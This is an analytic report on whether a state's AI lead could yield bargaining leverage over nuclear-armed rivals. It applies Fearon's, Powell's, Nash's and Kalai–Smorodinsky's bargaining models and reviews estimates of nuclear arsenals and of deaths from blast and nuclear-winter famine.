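# Nuclear war costs as a limit on the bargaining leverage of AI superiority

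## The bargaining model of war and second-strike forces

States usually settle disputes over territory, alliances or trade without fighting, but they bargain knowing that either side could go to war. A state with good prospects in a war can therefore demand more. Artificial intelligence (AI) might greatly improve those prospects through better weapons, faster analysis of intelligence or a larger economy to pay for both. If AI raised one state's chance of winning a war from 50% to 95%, how much more could that state demand from a rival with nuclear weapons?

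State A leads in AI, and its rival, state B, has nuclear weapons. A has AI superiority if its lead is large enough to change what it can do militarily or economically relative to B. A's leverage is the change in settlement terms it gets because its power has grown. Leverage differs from power because a state may grow much stronger and still get the same terms. Whether A's terms would change depends largely on what a war would cost, and political scientists' standard tool for working this out is the bargaining model of war.

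### Fearon's model

In *Rationalist explanations for war* (1995), James Fearon asked why states fight when war destroys things that both sides value. Whatever division a war produces, both sides would have done better to agree on it beforehand and keep what the fighting consumed. An explanation of war between rational states must therefore identify what prevented such a deal. Fearon reduced the dispute to a few quantities to show that a deal always exists.

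A and B dispute a stake worth 1. A peaceful settlement gives A a share x and leaves B with 1 − x. If the stake is territory, for example, x is the fraction that A controls. If the two sides fight, A wins with probability p, and the winner takes the whole stake. Fighting also imposes costs of c_A on A and c_B on B. A's expected value for war is therefore p − c_A, and B's is 1 − p − c_B.

A prefers a settlement to war if its share, x, exceeds p − c_A. B prefers the settlement if its own share, 1 − x, exceeds 1 − p − c_B, which means x must be below p + c_B. Both sides therefore prefer any settlement between p − c_A and p + c_B to fighting. This interval, called the bargaining range, has width c_A + c_B, so it exists whenever war has any cost. Shares must lie between 0 and 1, so the range is cut off at those limits if either endpoint falls outside them.

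In Fearon's example, two players must divide $100 and may keep whatever split they agree on. Either can instead choose war, which costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100. War is therefore worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each player, and neither will accept less than that in bargaining. Any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than war. Each player's share can fall anywhere between $30 and $70, and this $40 range equals their combined cost of war.

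The result requires three assumptions, none of which Fearon considered especially strong. The stake must be divisible, or the parties must be able to compensate each other with money or concessions on other issues. Leaders must not prefer a coin toss for the whole stake to a certain half of it. There must also be one true value of p, which rational states know exists even if their estimates of it differ.

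Differing estimates of who would win are a practical problem with AI. If both players in the $100 game feel sure of winning, each values war at $80 and no split can satisfy them both. Fearon attributed such disagreements between rational leaders to private information that they have reasons to hide or exaggerate. A lead in AI could easily be private. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that rivals might not notice a sudden leap in a state's ability to process intelligence it already collects. B will not change its offer because of an advantage it cannot see, so A would have to reveal the advantage, which might help B prepare against it. The calculations below assume that both sides know p.

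### How the costs of war loosen the tie to win probability

When p rises from 0.50 to 0.95, both ends of the bargaining range move up by 0.45, except where the bounds of 0 and 1 limit the shift. How much this guarantees A depends on the width of the range. The table applies Fearon's formulas to four levels of cost, with both sides bearing the same cost at each level.

| Cost of war to each side | Range at p = 0.50 | Range at p = 0.95 | Smallest possible gain for A |
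|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 0.90 to 1 | 0.35 |
| 0.20 | 0.30 to 0.70 | 0.75 to 1 | 0.05 |
| 0.50 | 0 to 1 | 0.45 to 1 | none |
| 2.00 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 1 | none |

When war costs little, every acceptable settlement lies close to p, so the terms have to change when p does. At a cost of 0.05 to each side, A's share must grow by at least 0.35, because the most A could have received before the change was 0.55 and the least it will accept afterward is 0.90. The second row is the $100 game, where A could have received as much as $70 at even odds and will take no less than $75 at 95%, so its guaranteed gain is only $5. At a cost of half the stake, the old and new ranges overlap and A is not guaranteed any gain. At twice the stake, both sides prefer every possible division to war, whether A's odds are even or 95%. Win probability then rules out no settlement, although it could still affect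 the outcome through whatever rule or habit the parties use to choose among them.

The lower end of the range, p − c_A, is the least that A must receive to refrain from fighting, and this minimum gives a credible threat of war its force. Once c_A exceeds 1, the lower end stays at 0 however high p goes. The upper end, p + c_B, is the most that B would concede rather than fight, and it may well rise as A grows stronger. But if B knows that A would be worse off fighting than accepting nothing, B doesn't need to concede anything to prevent a war.

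These costs are ratios; in Fearon's formulation, c_A is the cost of war to A divided by what A could gain by winning. A war that costs A $20 has a c_A of 0.20 when $100 is at stake, 0.02 when $1,000 is, and 2 when $10 is. Fearon remarked that c_A and c_B would be large between two states with little to gain from beating each other, even if neither expected much damage. The cost of nuclear war in this model therefore depends on what is at stake. The same exchange of weapons has a higher relative cost in a dispute over an island than in one over a state's independence. The two sides may also value the same stake very differently. Kim Jong Un, for example, presumably cares more about keeping power in North Korea than any foreign government cares about removing him.

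### Second-strike forces and mutual assured destruction

Nuclear weapons make c_A large, and they also break the link between c_A and p, A's chance of winning. In a chapter on advanced AI in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a RAND collection, Fearon draws on the deterrence theorist Thomas Schelling's point that a state can use nuclear weapons against an enemy's population without first defeating its army. Before 1945, an army strong enough to win could usually also keep the enemy away from its own side's cities, so a better chance of victory tended to mean a lower c_A. Against a nuclear-armed state, A could raise p to 0.95 or even to 1, and c_A might hardly fall.

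B's weapons have this effect only if A cannot destroy them before B uses them. A second-strike force is a set of nuclear weapons able to survive an attack and retaliate. The United States spreads its weapons across missiles in hardened silos, submarines and bombers. Russia and China also put missiles on trucks that can move and hide, while Britain relies on submarines alone. A single submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads, according to Winter-Levy in the interview with 80,000 Hours, so an attacker that missed even one submarine would probably lose any chance of a meaningful victory. Deterrence therefore depends less on how many weapons B owns than on how many would survive A's best attack and whether B could still order their use.

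When two rivals both have second-strike forces, neither can escape devastation by shooting first. Theorists call this condition mutual assured destruction, and it has restrained the great powers since the late 1950s. Destruction is "assured" in the sense that an attack would bring devastating retaliation. In *Nuclear Weapons and the Future of American Power* (2026), James Acton and Ankit Panda of the Carnegie Endowment use the term "mutual nuclear vulnerability" for much the same situation, in which each side can inflict catastrophic damage even after absorbing a large attack on its nuclear forces.

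Fearon's formula shows why a deliberate all-out war is irrational under these conditions. Suppose, for illustration, that A's loss from the destruction of its major cities would be ten times the value of the stake. A's value for war is then 0.50 − 10 = −9.50 at even odds and 0.95 − 10 = −9.05 after AI has improved them. Certain victory would bring it to −9. A's worst outcome in bargaining is to get none of the stake, which has a value of 0. A would therefore rather give up the whole stake than fight for it and win. Its threat to start such a war is not credible, and better odds do almost nothing to change that.

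This argument depends on c_A being well above 1 whatever A does, and American strategists disagree about whether a state can lower its own c_A enough to matter. According to Acton and Panda, current US strategy rests partly on the premise that "victory is possible" in a nuclear war. US war plans include pre-emptive strikes on an adversary's nuclear forces, command systems and leaders to reduce the harm the United States would suffer, an approach strategists call damage limitation. Critics argue that no such strike would make a meaningful difference against Russia or China, since both would take steps to keep their forces survivable. Acton and Panda do not try to settle this disagreement. Evidence is very scarce because nuclear weapons have not been used in war for eighty years and few crises have made their use plausible.

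A further condition is that B must be willing to use nuclear weapons first, and accept A's nuclear reply, if A attacks with conventional forces and is winning. A government facing its own destruction might do this, but the threat is much harder to believe when the stakes are lower. Ukraine, which has no nuclear weapons, has kept trying to retake the four territories that Russia annexed from 2022 onward, despite Vladimir Putin's nuclear threats in their defence, and it even seized land inside Russia's Kursk region. The American arsenal also did not keep Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, argue that the invasion did not threaten the existence of the United States, so a threat to risk a Russian counterstrike over it would not have been credible. If B would not use nuclear weapons, c_A is only the cost of a conventional war, and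 p matters again.

### The claim and its main rival

Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official responsible for technology and national security, apply this reasoning to AI in *Could AI Change Nuclear Deterrence* (2025). They argue that the winner of the AI race would gain real economic and military advantages but could not fully impose its political preferences on its main rivals while their nuclear deterrents survived. In the later interview, Winter-Levy spoke of an upper bound on coercion. Pressure over lesser matters may work, but pressure on a nuclear-armed state's core interests, such as its territorial integrity or the survival of its regime, risks nuclear escalation, which the stronger side has good reason to avoid. The claim to test is therefore that A, even with AI superiority, cannot coerce B over its core interests while B's second-strike force survives.

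Fearon reaches nearly the same conclusion in his chapter for Kreps and colleagues. He uses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which usually means AI able to match or exceed people across a broad range of tasks, to cover everything from current models to hypothetical superintelligence. He still expects it to give only limited coercive leverage over nuclear states. He thinks whoever had it might do much better against countries without nuclear weapons, or in a contest over marginal territory. Goldstein and Salib similarly expect that if the United States lost the AGI race but nuclear deterrence held, it could still defend its own soil, though it could no longer police the globe.

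These writers cite present-day gaps in power that are already enormous. The American economy is almost 15 times the size of Russia's and almost 1,000 times that of North Korea's, yet the United States struggles to get its way with either. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and about 7% of the United States'. Fearon thinks such a country would once have been basically helpless against a determined great power unless it was allied with another, but that its nuclear forces now make it quite secure against invasion. These comparisons show that wealth and conventional strength give little leverage over such states on matters they care about. They are weaker evidence that nuclear weapons are the reason, because Seoul lies within reach of a conventional missile barrage from the North, as Fearon notes, so an attack on North Korea would be very costly even if it had no nuclear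 weapons. The crucial condition also doesn't vary across these cases, because in none of them has the stronger state been able to count on disarming the weaker one.

The main rival view starts from that condition. In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026), Govind Pimpale argues that mutual assured destruction has lasted because a disarming strike (an attack meant to destroy or disable a rival's nuclear forces before they can be used) has been prohibitively expensive rather than physically impossible. He estimates that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware by a factor of ten. A leading state could then build sensors, missiles and interceptors faster than a lagging rival could pay for countermeasures. Pimpale expects that such a state would have "enormous leverage" even if it never used a nuclear weapon, because it could credibly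 threaten to win almost any war. Others have gone further. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, has suggested that superintelligent AI could find an adversary's nuclear weapons with advanced sensors and disable them with billions of tiny drones. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang have written of AI that might give one state complete dominance over its rivals.

Pimpale and the defenders of deterrence disagree less about bargaining than their conclusions suggest. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept that a state able to escape retaliation would have unrivalled power to coerce, and that very rapid progress in AI could leave rivals no time to adapt for a period. The two sides differ mainly in their forecasts of A's war costs, c_A. An AI lead that only helps A win battles raises p but leaves A's cities exposed. If the lead also let A destroy B's weapons, cut B's leaders off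 from them or intercept the missiles in flight, c_A would fall. In the $100 game, a player whose war costs drop from $1,000 to $20 can credibly threaten war again.

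## How win probability affects the settlement when war is very costly

When war costs each side more than the stake is worth, Fearon's bargaining range includes every possible division of the stake, from A getting nothing to A getting everything. A's share then depends on how the two sides choose a settlement from that range, and p may still affect their choice.

Game theorists have proposed several rules for predicting the settlement, and these give very different results when war is very costly. Under one rule, a higher chance of winning doesn't increase A's share if A already holds half the stake and war would cost it the equivalent of the other half. Under another, a rise in p from 0.50 to 0.95 increases A's share by 0.45 even if war would cost each side ten times the stake. The calculations below cover four rules and assume that both sides know p and, with one exception, each other's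 costs. They also assume that both sides are risk-neutral, meaning that they value a 50% chance of the whole stake the same as a certain half.

### Ultimatums

The simplest rule lets one side make a single offer, and refusal means war. If A makes the offer, it demands the most that B would concede rather than fight, up to the whole stake:

x = min(1, p + c_B).

If B makes the offer, it leaves A the least that A will accept, which is A's value for war or, if that is negative, nothing:

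x = max(0, p − c_A).

When war costs each side 0.1, the settlement still depends heavily on p, A's probability of winning. As p rises from 0.50 to 0.95, A's demand rises from 0.60 to the whole stake, and B's offer, if B issues the ultimatum instead, rises from 0.40 to 0.85. When war costs each side 1, p makes no difference over this range. A can demand the whole stake even at 0.50, and B can leave A with nothing even at 0.95, so the right to issue the ultimatum is worth the whole stake.

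The problem with this rule is that it assumes refusal leads to war. If war would cost A ten times the stake, A would rather keep its current share than fight when B refuses its demand, and B knows this. Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989), in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, follow Schelling in doubting that bargainers can often bind themselves to a final offer. An opponent can dismiss the threat as "mere bombast" unless carrying it out after a refusal would serve the threatener's interests.

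A state can avoid this problem by acting first and leaving its rival to start the war. If A occupies a disputed island, for example, the occupation becomes the new status quo unless B attacks to reverse it, and a large c_B will deter B from attacking. Robert Powell's *Stability and the Distribution of Power* (1996) describes an earlier model of Fearon's in these terms. But if war is costly enough, the seizure would work as well when A has even odds of winning as when it has a 95% chance, and B could do the same to A. AI might help A carry out such a seizure quickly, but that is a different advantage from a better chance of winning the war that might follow.

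### When a state must choose to start the war

Powell's own model replaces the ultimatum with offers that two states take turns making for as long as they like. A state that has just received an offer can accept it, reject it and make a counteroffer, or attack. Until they agree or fight, A keeps its status quo share, q, and B keeps 1 − q. War is the same costly gamble as in Fearon's model, but Powell subtracts its costs in every later period as well, so c_A is a lasting loss to be weighed against a lasting gain. A lasting loss represents the destruction of cities better than a one-off loss, which would matter less to a patient state that expected to hold its winnings for decades.

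Powell calls a state dissatisfied if it prefers fighting to the status quo. A is dissatisfied if p − c_A is greater than q, and B is dissatisfied if 1 − p − c_B is greater than 1 − q. They can't both be dissatisfied, because adding the two conditions gives 1 − c_A − c_B > 1, which is impossible if war has any cost.

If neither state is dissatisfied, neither can credibly threaten war and the status quo stands. If A is dissatisfied, B offers it exactly p − c_A, the smallest share that will keep it from attacking. B has no reason to offer more, since A's only alternative is to fight. B won't offer less either, because the war that followed would leave it worse off than the concession by c_A + c_B. The settlement is therefore

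x = q if p − c_A ≤ q, and x = p − c_A if p − c_A > q,

as long as B is satisfied. If B is the dissatisfied one, A buys it off in the same way and x falls to p + c_B. Better odds can then help A by weakening B's threat, even if A has no threat of its own.

This rule sets a ceiling on how costly war can be before A loses its threat altogether. Since p cannot exceed 1, war can never be worth more than 1 − c_A to A. If that is no better than q, A will not fight at any odds. A therefore has no credible threat of war at any p once

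c_A ≥ 1 − q.

If A and B each hold $50 of a $100 stake, victory can bring A only another $50, so A would not start a war that cost it $50 or more even if it were certain to win. This limit is lower for a state that already has most of what it wants. If A holds 0.2 of the stake, it can credibly threaten a war that costs it less than 0.8 of the stake, but if it holds 0.9, the war must cost it less than 0.1. Even when the cost is below the limit, A's probability of winning, p, must exceed the sum of its status quo share, q, and its cost of war, c_A, before the settlement changes. If q is 0.5 and c_A is 0.3, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 does not change the settlement, but raising it to 0.95 gives A 0.65 of the stake.

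The same reasoning applies to lawsuits, which Powell discusses in a companion paper, *Bargaining in the Shadow of Power* (1996). A plaintiff with a 95% chance of winning $100 at trial would still lose money by going to court if her legal costs were $200. A defendant who knows her costs can therefore ignore her case.

Powell's companion paper also covers disputes in which an agreement would create something new to share. Suppose a military standoff wastes a fifth of the stake's value, leaving A with 0.5 and B with 0.3. If they were equally patient and neither could use force, they would split the recovered 0.2 evenly and A would get 0.6. A's threat of war now matters only if A expects more than 0.6 from fighting, so the ceiling falls from 0.5 to 0.4. A gains 0.1 over the status quo, but none of that gain comes from its odds of winning a war.

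#### Whether the ceiling survives other assumptions

Powell's exact terms depend on when states can attack. In his model a state can attack only when responding to an offer, so B need only give a dissatisfied A its value for war. Leventoğlu and Tarar (2008), in *Does Private Information Lead to Delay or War in Crisis Bargaining?*, allowed either state to attack at any time. This gives a dissatisfied state some bargaining power, and if both sides are patient it may get anything from p − c_A up to p + c_B. With q at 0.5, costs of 0.1 and p at 0.95, Powell's rule gives A 0.85, whereas this version allows A to get as much as the whole stake. A's share could therefore jump when it crosses the threshold. But if both states are satisfied, the status quo survives in this version too, so the ceiling on c_A is the same.

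Uncertainty about costs is more of a threat to the result. In Powell's main analysis, each state knows p but thinks the other's cost is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. B then has to weigh conceding more against running a higher risk of attack. With p at 0.95, q at 0.5 and c_B at 0.5, his formula gives a best offer of 0.70. If A's cost is below 0.25, it rejects this offer and attacks. If its cost is 0.8, it accepts, although war was worth only 0.15 to it and it would never have fought to change the status quo. B's uncertainty gives this A leverage it would not have if B knew its cost. The uncertainty can also lead to war. Averaged over all the costs B might have, the probability of war is 0 when p equals q and about 25% when p is 0.95 and q is 0.5.

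These effects disappear if B is sure that A's costs lie above the ceiling. B need not know whether war would cost A ten or a hundred times the stake, because A would not fight in either case. Whether the effects occur depends on the lowest cost that B considers possible. An AI breakthrough might therefore give A leverage without lowering c_A, if it made B suspect that A could escape retaliation.

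### When a breakdown leads to war without anyone choosing it

In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed a different approach. Two rational bargainers, he argued, will choose the agreement that maximises the product of their gains over what they would get by failing to agree. If failing to agree means war, A's gain from a settlement x is x − (p − c_A), and B's gain is (p + c_B) − x. The two gains always add up to c_A + c_B, so their product is largest when they are equal. This puts x halfway between p − c_A and p + c_B:

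x = p + (c_B − c_A)/2,

with x set to 0 or 1 if the formula gives a value outside those limits. If the costs are equal, they cancel and A's share is simply p. An improvement in A's odds from 50% to 95% then raises its share from 0.50 to 0.95, whether war would cost a tenth of the stake or ten times as much.

The costs cancel because they are the same for A and B. Suppose war costs each side 10. At p = 0.95, war is worth −9.05 to A and −9.95 to B. Compared with an even split, A would therefore lose 9.55 if bargaining broke down, and B would lose 10.45. B has more to lose until A's share reaches 0.95, where each side would lose exactly 10.

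Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* what kind of negotiation would produce this result. In one of their two models, the parties alternate offers, and every refusal carries some risk that the talks will collapse without either party choosing to end them. As this risk becomes very small, the outcome approaches Nash's solution, where the disagreement payoffs are what each party would get if the talks collapsed. In the other model, the parties settle because they are impatient, and Nash's solution requires a different disagreement point.

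A numerical example shows how a tiny risk can have such a large effect. *ECO2030* (Osborne 2018), a set of lecture slides, gives formulas for the offers that risk-neutral players make. Suppose each refusal brings a 0.1% chance of war, with p at 0.95 and costs of 10. A then demands 0.955, and B offers A 0.945 when its turn comes. If B rejects A's demand and no war follows, B's share rises from 0.045 to 0.055. But a 0.1% chance of losing about 10 is an expected loss of about 0.01, which cancels the gain, so B does no better by refusing.

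This result depends on the two sides having similar costs, as they do in the equal-cost example. If war would cost A 12 and B 10, the formula gives p − 1, so A gets nothing whatever its odds of winning. With the costs reversed, it gives p + 1, and A gets everything. A cost difference of twice the stake is always enough to fix the settlement at one end, regardless of p. For p to have any influence, the two sides' costs would have to be within about 20% of each other at costs of around 10, and within about 2% at costs of around 100.

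Such differences could easily arise, because each side measures its costs against the value it places on the stake. If a war did the same damage to both sides but B cared twice as much about the outcome, c_A would be twice c_B. If c_A is 10 and c_B is 5, A gets nothing under Nash's formula, even if A is certain to win. A's share rises one for one with p when costs are equal, but equal costs become increasingly rare when costs are very high.

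### When each side considers how much it could gain

Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky proposed another solution in 1975, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. In this model, Nash's solution instead equalises the two sides' gains over war.

Suppose both sides have war costs of c, and c is large enough for the bargaining range to cover the whole stake. A's best possible settlement is then 1, which would give it a gain over war of 1 − (p − c), or 1 − p + c. B's best possible settlement leaves A with nothing and gives B a gain of p + c. If both sides get the same fraction of these maximum gains, then

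(x − p + c)/(1 − p + c) = (p + c − x)/(p + c).

Solving for x gives

x = (p + c)/(1 + 2c).

Each increase of 0.01 in p adds 0.01/(1 + 2c) to A's share, so higher costs weaken the effect of p gradually, without the sudden cutoff in Powell's model. When the cost equals the stake, A's share rises by a third of the increase in p. When the cost is ten times the stake, it rises by a twenty-first.

As war becomes more costly, win probability affects the settlement less because the two sides' maximum gains become more alike. At a cost of 10 and p = 0.95, A would gain 10.05 by avoiding war and taking the whole stake, and B would gain 10.95 by doing the same. Almost all of either gain comes from avoiding war, and the odds of winning affect only the small remainder. The settlement gives A 0.52 of the stake, close to an even split. A's share would be the same even if A had held 90% of the stake beforehand,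 because this rule, like Nash's with war as the disagreement point, ignores the status quo.

### Comparing the four rules

The table shows A's share at p = 0.50 and at p = 0.95, with the gain in brackets. Both sides bear the same cost, and q is 0.5. The figures were calculated for this report from the formulas above and do not come from the cited papers.

| Rule | Cost of 0.1 to each side | Cost of 1 | Cost of 10 |
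|---|---|---|---|
| Ultimatum by A | 0.60 to 1 (0.40) | 1 to 1 (0) | 1 to 1 (0) |
| Ultimatum by B | 0.40 to 0.85 (0.45) | 0 to 0 (0) | 0 to 0 (0) |
| Powell | 0.50 to 0.85 (0.35) | 0.50 to 0.50 (0) | 0.50 to 0.50 (0) |
| Nash, with war as the disagreement point | 0.50 to 0.95 (0.45) | 0.50 to 0.95 (0.45) | 0.50 to 0.95 (0.45) |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0.50 to 0.94 (0.44) | 0.50 to 0.65 (0.15) | 0.50 to 0.52 (0.02) |

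At a cost of 0.1, the bargaining range is too narrow to cover the whole stake, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky figures in that column come from the equal-fractions principle rather than the simplified formula. The rules roughly agree in this column, and all give A a large gain when its odds improve greatly. They diverge as war becomes more costly. When war costs ten times the stake, A's better odds gain it nothing in three rows, almost nothing in the Kalai–Smorodinsky row and 0.45 in the Nash row. Anyone who claims that nuclear weapons remove the leverage from AI superiority must therefore explain why Nash's rule, with war as the disagreement point, is wrong for the dispute in question.

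### Which rule fits a dispute between nuclear powers

Powell's rule and Nash's differ over whether war starts only if somebody decides to start it. Economists have dealt with the same issue in wage bargaining, where a worker might have a job offer from another firm. The offer is an outside option because it pays her nothing unless she leaves. According to Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein's survey, it has no effect on her wage unless it is better than what she would have negotiated without it. If it is better, she gets its value and her employer keeps the rest. By contrast, Osborne points out that improving a player's payoff from an accidental breakdown always improves that player's terms, even if the payoff is still much worse than the agreement.

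When war happens only if somebody chooses it, the disagreement payoffs should be what each side receives while the dispute continues. In a strike, these are the incomes of the workers and the firm during the stoppage. In a dispute between states, they are the status quo shares, q and 1 − q. With these payoffs, a new agreement creates no gain for Nash's formula to divide, so x stays at q. War then only sets a minimum that A must get, which is Powell's result. Binmore and Eguia (2017), in *Bargaining with Outside Options*, draw the same distinction between deadlock, where the parties keep disagreeing forever, and breakdown, where one of them walks out for good. They complain that studies of wage bargaining commonly put the breakdown payoffs into Nash's formula where the deadlock payoffs belong. *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics* criticises legal scholars for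 a similar mistake.

This distinction has some experimental support. In *An Outside Option Experiment*, Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989) tested the prediction that an outside option affects a deal only if a bargainer would really take it, and report that the prediction performed well. This suggests that people discount threats their opponents would not want to carry out. The experiment is weaker evidence about leaders in a nuclear crisis, who may be frightened, badly informed or unsure whether their rivals are weighing costs and benefits at all.

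Abreu and Manea's *Bargaining Foundations for the Outside Option Principle* also qualifies the theory. It studies a seller who can trade with either of two buyers. The standard prediction holds if everyone's behaviour depends only on the current situation. If behaviour can also depend on earlier events in the negotiation, many other prices are possible, some much better for the seller. A and B have no third party to turn to, so the result does not carry over directly, but it shows that outside-option predictions can depend on what bargainers expect after an unusual move.

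Powell's rule is the better guide when A threatens to launch an all-out war deliberately, because A would have to order an attack that would leave it worse off. This supports the claim that a state with AI superiority can't use such a threat to coerce a rival whose second-strike force survives. Nash's rule, with war as the disagreement point, fits a crisis in which a false alarm or a local commander could start the war while the governments were still talking. A's odds of winning could then affect the terms of the settlement, even though A would never choose to fight.

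The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is harder to connect to war. Binmore and colleagues' survey describes a procedure, devised by Hervé Moulin, that would lead two bargainers to the settlement the rule prescribes. They bid probabilities for the right to make the first proposal. If the bargaining reaches a counterproposal and the first proposer accepts it, a referee holds a lottery that may still replace the deal with the disagreement outcome. No referee could run such a lottery between peace and nuclear war, so the rule makes more sense as a description of negotiators who believe that both sides should give up similar proportions of what they hoped to win.

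Many disputes probably lie between Powell's case and Nash's. The status quo continues while the two sides argue, but there is some chance each year that war breaks out by itself. Call this chance h, and let d be the yearly rate at which both sides discount the future. Following the method that Binmore and colleagues use to combine impatience with a risk of breakdown, and treating the status quo as what each side receives in the meantime, gives

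x = (1 − w)q + w[p + (c_B − c_A)/2], where w = h/(h + d).

The weight w is the fraction of any increase in p that is added to A's share. If h is 0, x stays at q, as in Powell's model when both sides are satisfied. If h is much larger than d, x approaches Nash's result. With a 1% yearly risk of war, a discount rate of 4% and equal costs, w is 0.2, so raising p from 0.50 to 0.95 moves A's share from 0.50 to 0.59. This extension assumes that an agreement would end the risk of war, which gives both sides a reason to settle. It also treats h as given, although a state might raise it deliberately to pressure its rival.

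### Separating conventional war from nuclear damage

So far each side's war cost has been a single number. Now suppose that a war between A and B begins with conventional weapons and turns nuclear with probability r. If it stays conventional, A's AI superiority could decide it. Each side bears a conventional cost, k_A or k_B, whether or not the war escalates, and suffers additional nuclear damage, N_A or N_B, if it does. Suppose also that a nuclear exchange destroys the stake, so neither side wins it.

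A's value for war is then (1 − r)p − k_A − rN_A, because A can win the stake only if the war remains conventional. B's value is (1 − r)(1 − p) − k_B − rN_B. With these as the disagreement payoffs, Nash's rule gives

x = 1/2 + (1 − r)(p − 1/2) + [r(N_B − N_A) + k_B − k_A]/2,

again with x limited to values between 0 and 1. The formula stays the same if a nuclear exchange leaves each side with an equal chance of the stake instead of destroying it.

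Suppose first that each kind of cost is the same for both sides. The last term is then 0, so nuclear damage, however large, has no effect on the settlement. The probability of escalation still affects it, because A's military advantage is useless in a war that has turned nuclear. Raising p from 0.50 to 0.95 increases A's share by 0.405 if r is 10%, by 0.225 if r is 50% and by 0.045 if r is 90%.

Unequal nuclear damage can easily outweigh this effect. At r = 10% and with equal conventional costs, a difference of 19 times the stake between N_A and N_B is enough to fix the settlement at one end, whatever A's odds are. If N_A were 110 and N_B were 90, for example, A would get nothing even if it were certain to win the conventional war. Equal physical damage to both sides would produce this difference if B valued the stake only 22% more than A did. The formula also implies that A could gain more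 by reducing its own losses than by improving its odds. At r = 10%, cutting N_A by 8.1 times the stake would raise A's share as much as increasing p from 0.50 to 0.95, provided x stayed between 0 and 1 in both cases.

Under Powell's rule, A compares war with the status quo, not with B's losses, so equal damage to both sides does not cancel out. Suppose q is 0.5, k_A is 0.1 and N_A is ten times the stake. With a 95% chance of winning the conventional war, A would prefer fighting to the status quo only if the probability of escalation were below about 3.2%. Certain victory would raise that limit only to about 3.6%. If nuclear damage were a hundred times the stake, the limit with a 95% chance of winning would be about 0.35%.

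## How large nuclear war costs are compared with the stakes

The examples so far have assumed that nuclear war would cost each side ten or a hundred times the value of the stake. The real ratio depends on how many warheads B could deliver, how many people they would kill and how much the stake matters to each government. Researchers have estimated arsenals and deaths, though they disagree widely about how many people would die of famine. Nobody can measure how much a government values the stake, so the ratios below use assumed values for it.

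### Russian, Chinese and North Korean arsenals

In January 2026 Russia had about 4,400 warheads available for military use, China about 620 and North Korea about 60, according to Kristensen and Korda's *World nuclear forces* (2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Far fewer could strike a distant rival at short notice. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a regularly updated table from the Federation of American Scientists, lists 1,796 Russian warheads on long-range missiles or at bomber bases. Russia has almost as many warheads for shorter-range weapons. China has perhaps 34 warheads on its missiles and keeps the rest in storage.

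The two organisations' figures agree partly because the same researchers produce both. The Russian figure can be checked against one from the head of US Strategic Command, who put the stockpile at about 4,600 in March 2026. The North Korean figure is less reliable because nobody outside the country knows how many warheads it has assembled. The researchers work from an estimate that it has enough nuclear material for at least 90 warheads.

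China's warhead total is also changing quickly. The US Defense Department expects it to pass 1,000 by 2030. According to SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), that would still be only about a quarter of the current Russian or American stockpile. In *China's Nuclear Buildup*, Zhang (2026) argues from Chinese sources that the country's leaders have sized their force since the 1960s according to which country they saw as the main adversary. If so, China's current 620 warheads are a poor guide to the arsenal that a United States with a lead in AI would face in ten years.

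### Deaths from blast, fire and famine

The most widely cited estimates of deaths come from *Global food insecurity and famine*, a 2022 paper by Xia, Robock and colleagues. They modelled six wars in which burning cities send between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. In the smallest war, India and Pakistan use about 100 weapons. The explosions kill 27 million people and famine kills another 255 million within two years, according to CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia*. In the largest war, the United States, its allies and Russia use 4,400 weapons, which kill 360 million people directly, and more than 5 billion others starve to death.

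Famine kills so many more people than the explosions because soot high in the atmosphere makes the ground below colder, darker and drier. Rain washes smoke out of the lower atmosphere within weeks, but soot that rises higher absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and climbs further, to heights where it can stay for years. Robock, Xia and Mian (2026), in *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*, cite a finding that even 5 million tonnes of soot would cut world production of maize, wheat, rice and soybeans by about 12% in the first year.

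The death tolls also depend on how people respond. Robock and his co-authors estimate that the largest war would cause about 6 billion famine deaths. They assume that international trade stops, that people waste no food and eat half of all livestock in the first year, and that half of the crops grown as animal feed go to humans instead. They also assume that each country gives full rations to as many people as it can and the rest starve. Continued trade or emergency food production would lower the toll. But Robock and his co-authors think their estimate is probably too low, because it leaves out radioactive fallout and the loss of fertiliser, transport and public order.

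Other scientists doubt that so much soot would rise high enough. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires from a regional war and found only limited, short-lived cooling. Critics reply that the simulated plumes were dry. Moisture releases heat as it condenses, which carries smoke higher, so the simulation may underestimate how high the smoke would rise. Ross (2025), in *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?*, observes that university researchers tend to predict severe cooling, while researchers at the laboratories that design American nuclear weapons, including Reisner's Los Alamos, tend to doubt it. Ross thinks the laboratories have an institutional interest in their answer, but accepts that the uncertainties they point to are real.

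*Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that the US Congress requested from the National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, proposes four scenarios for future research, with 1, 150, 400 and 2,000 warheads. It does no modelling of its own and estimates no death tolls, and its remit excluded fallout. It finds the most uncertainty about how cities would burn and how societies would cope, the two questions that matter most here. It also considers a state more likely to use about half its arsenal than all of it, which some earlier studies had assumed.

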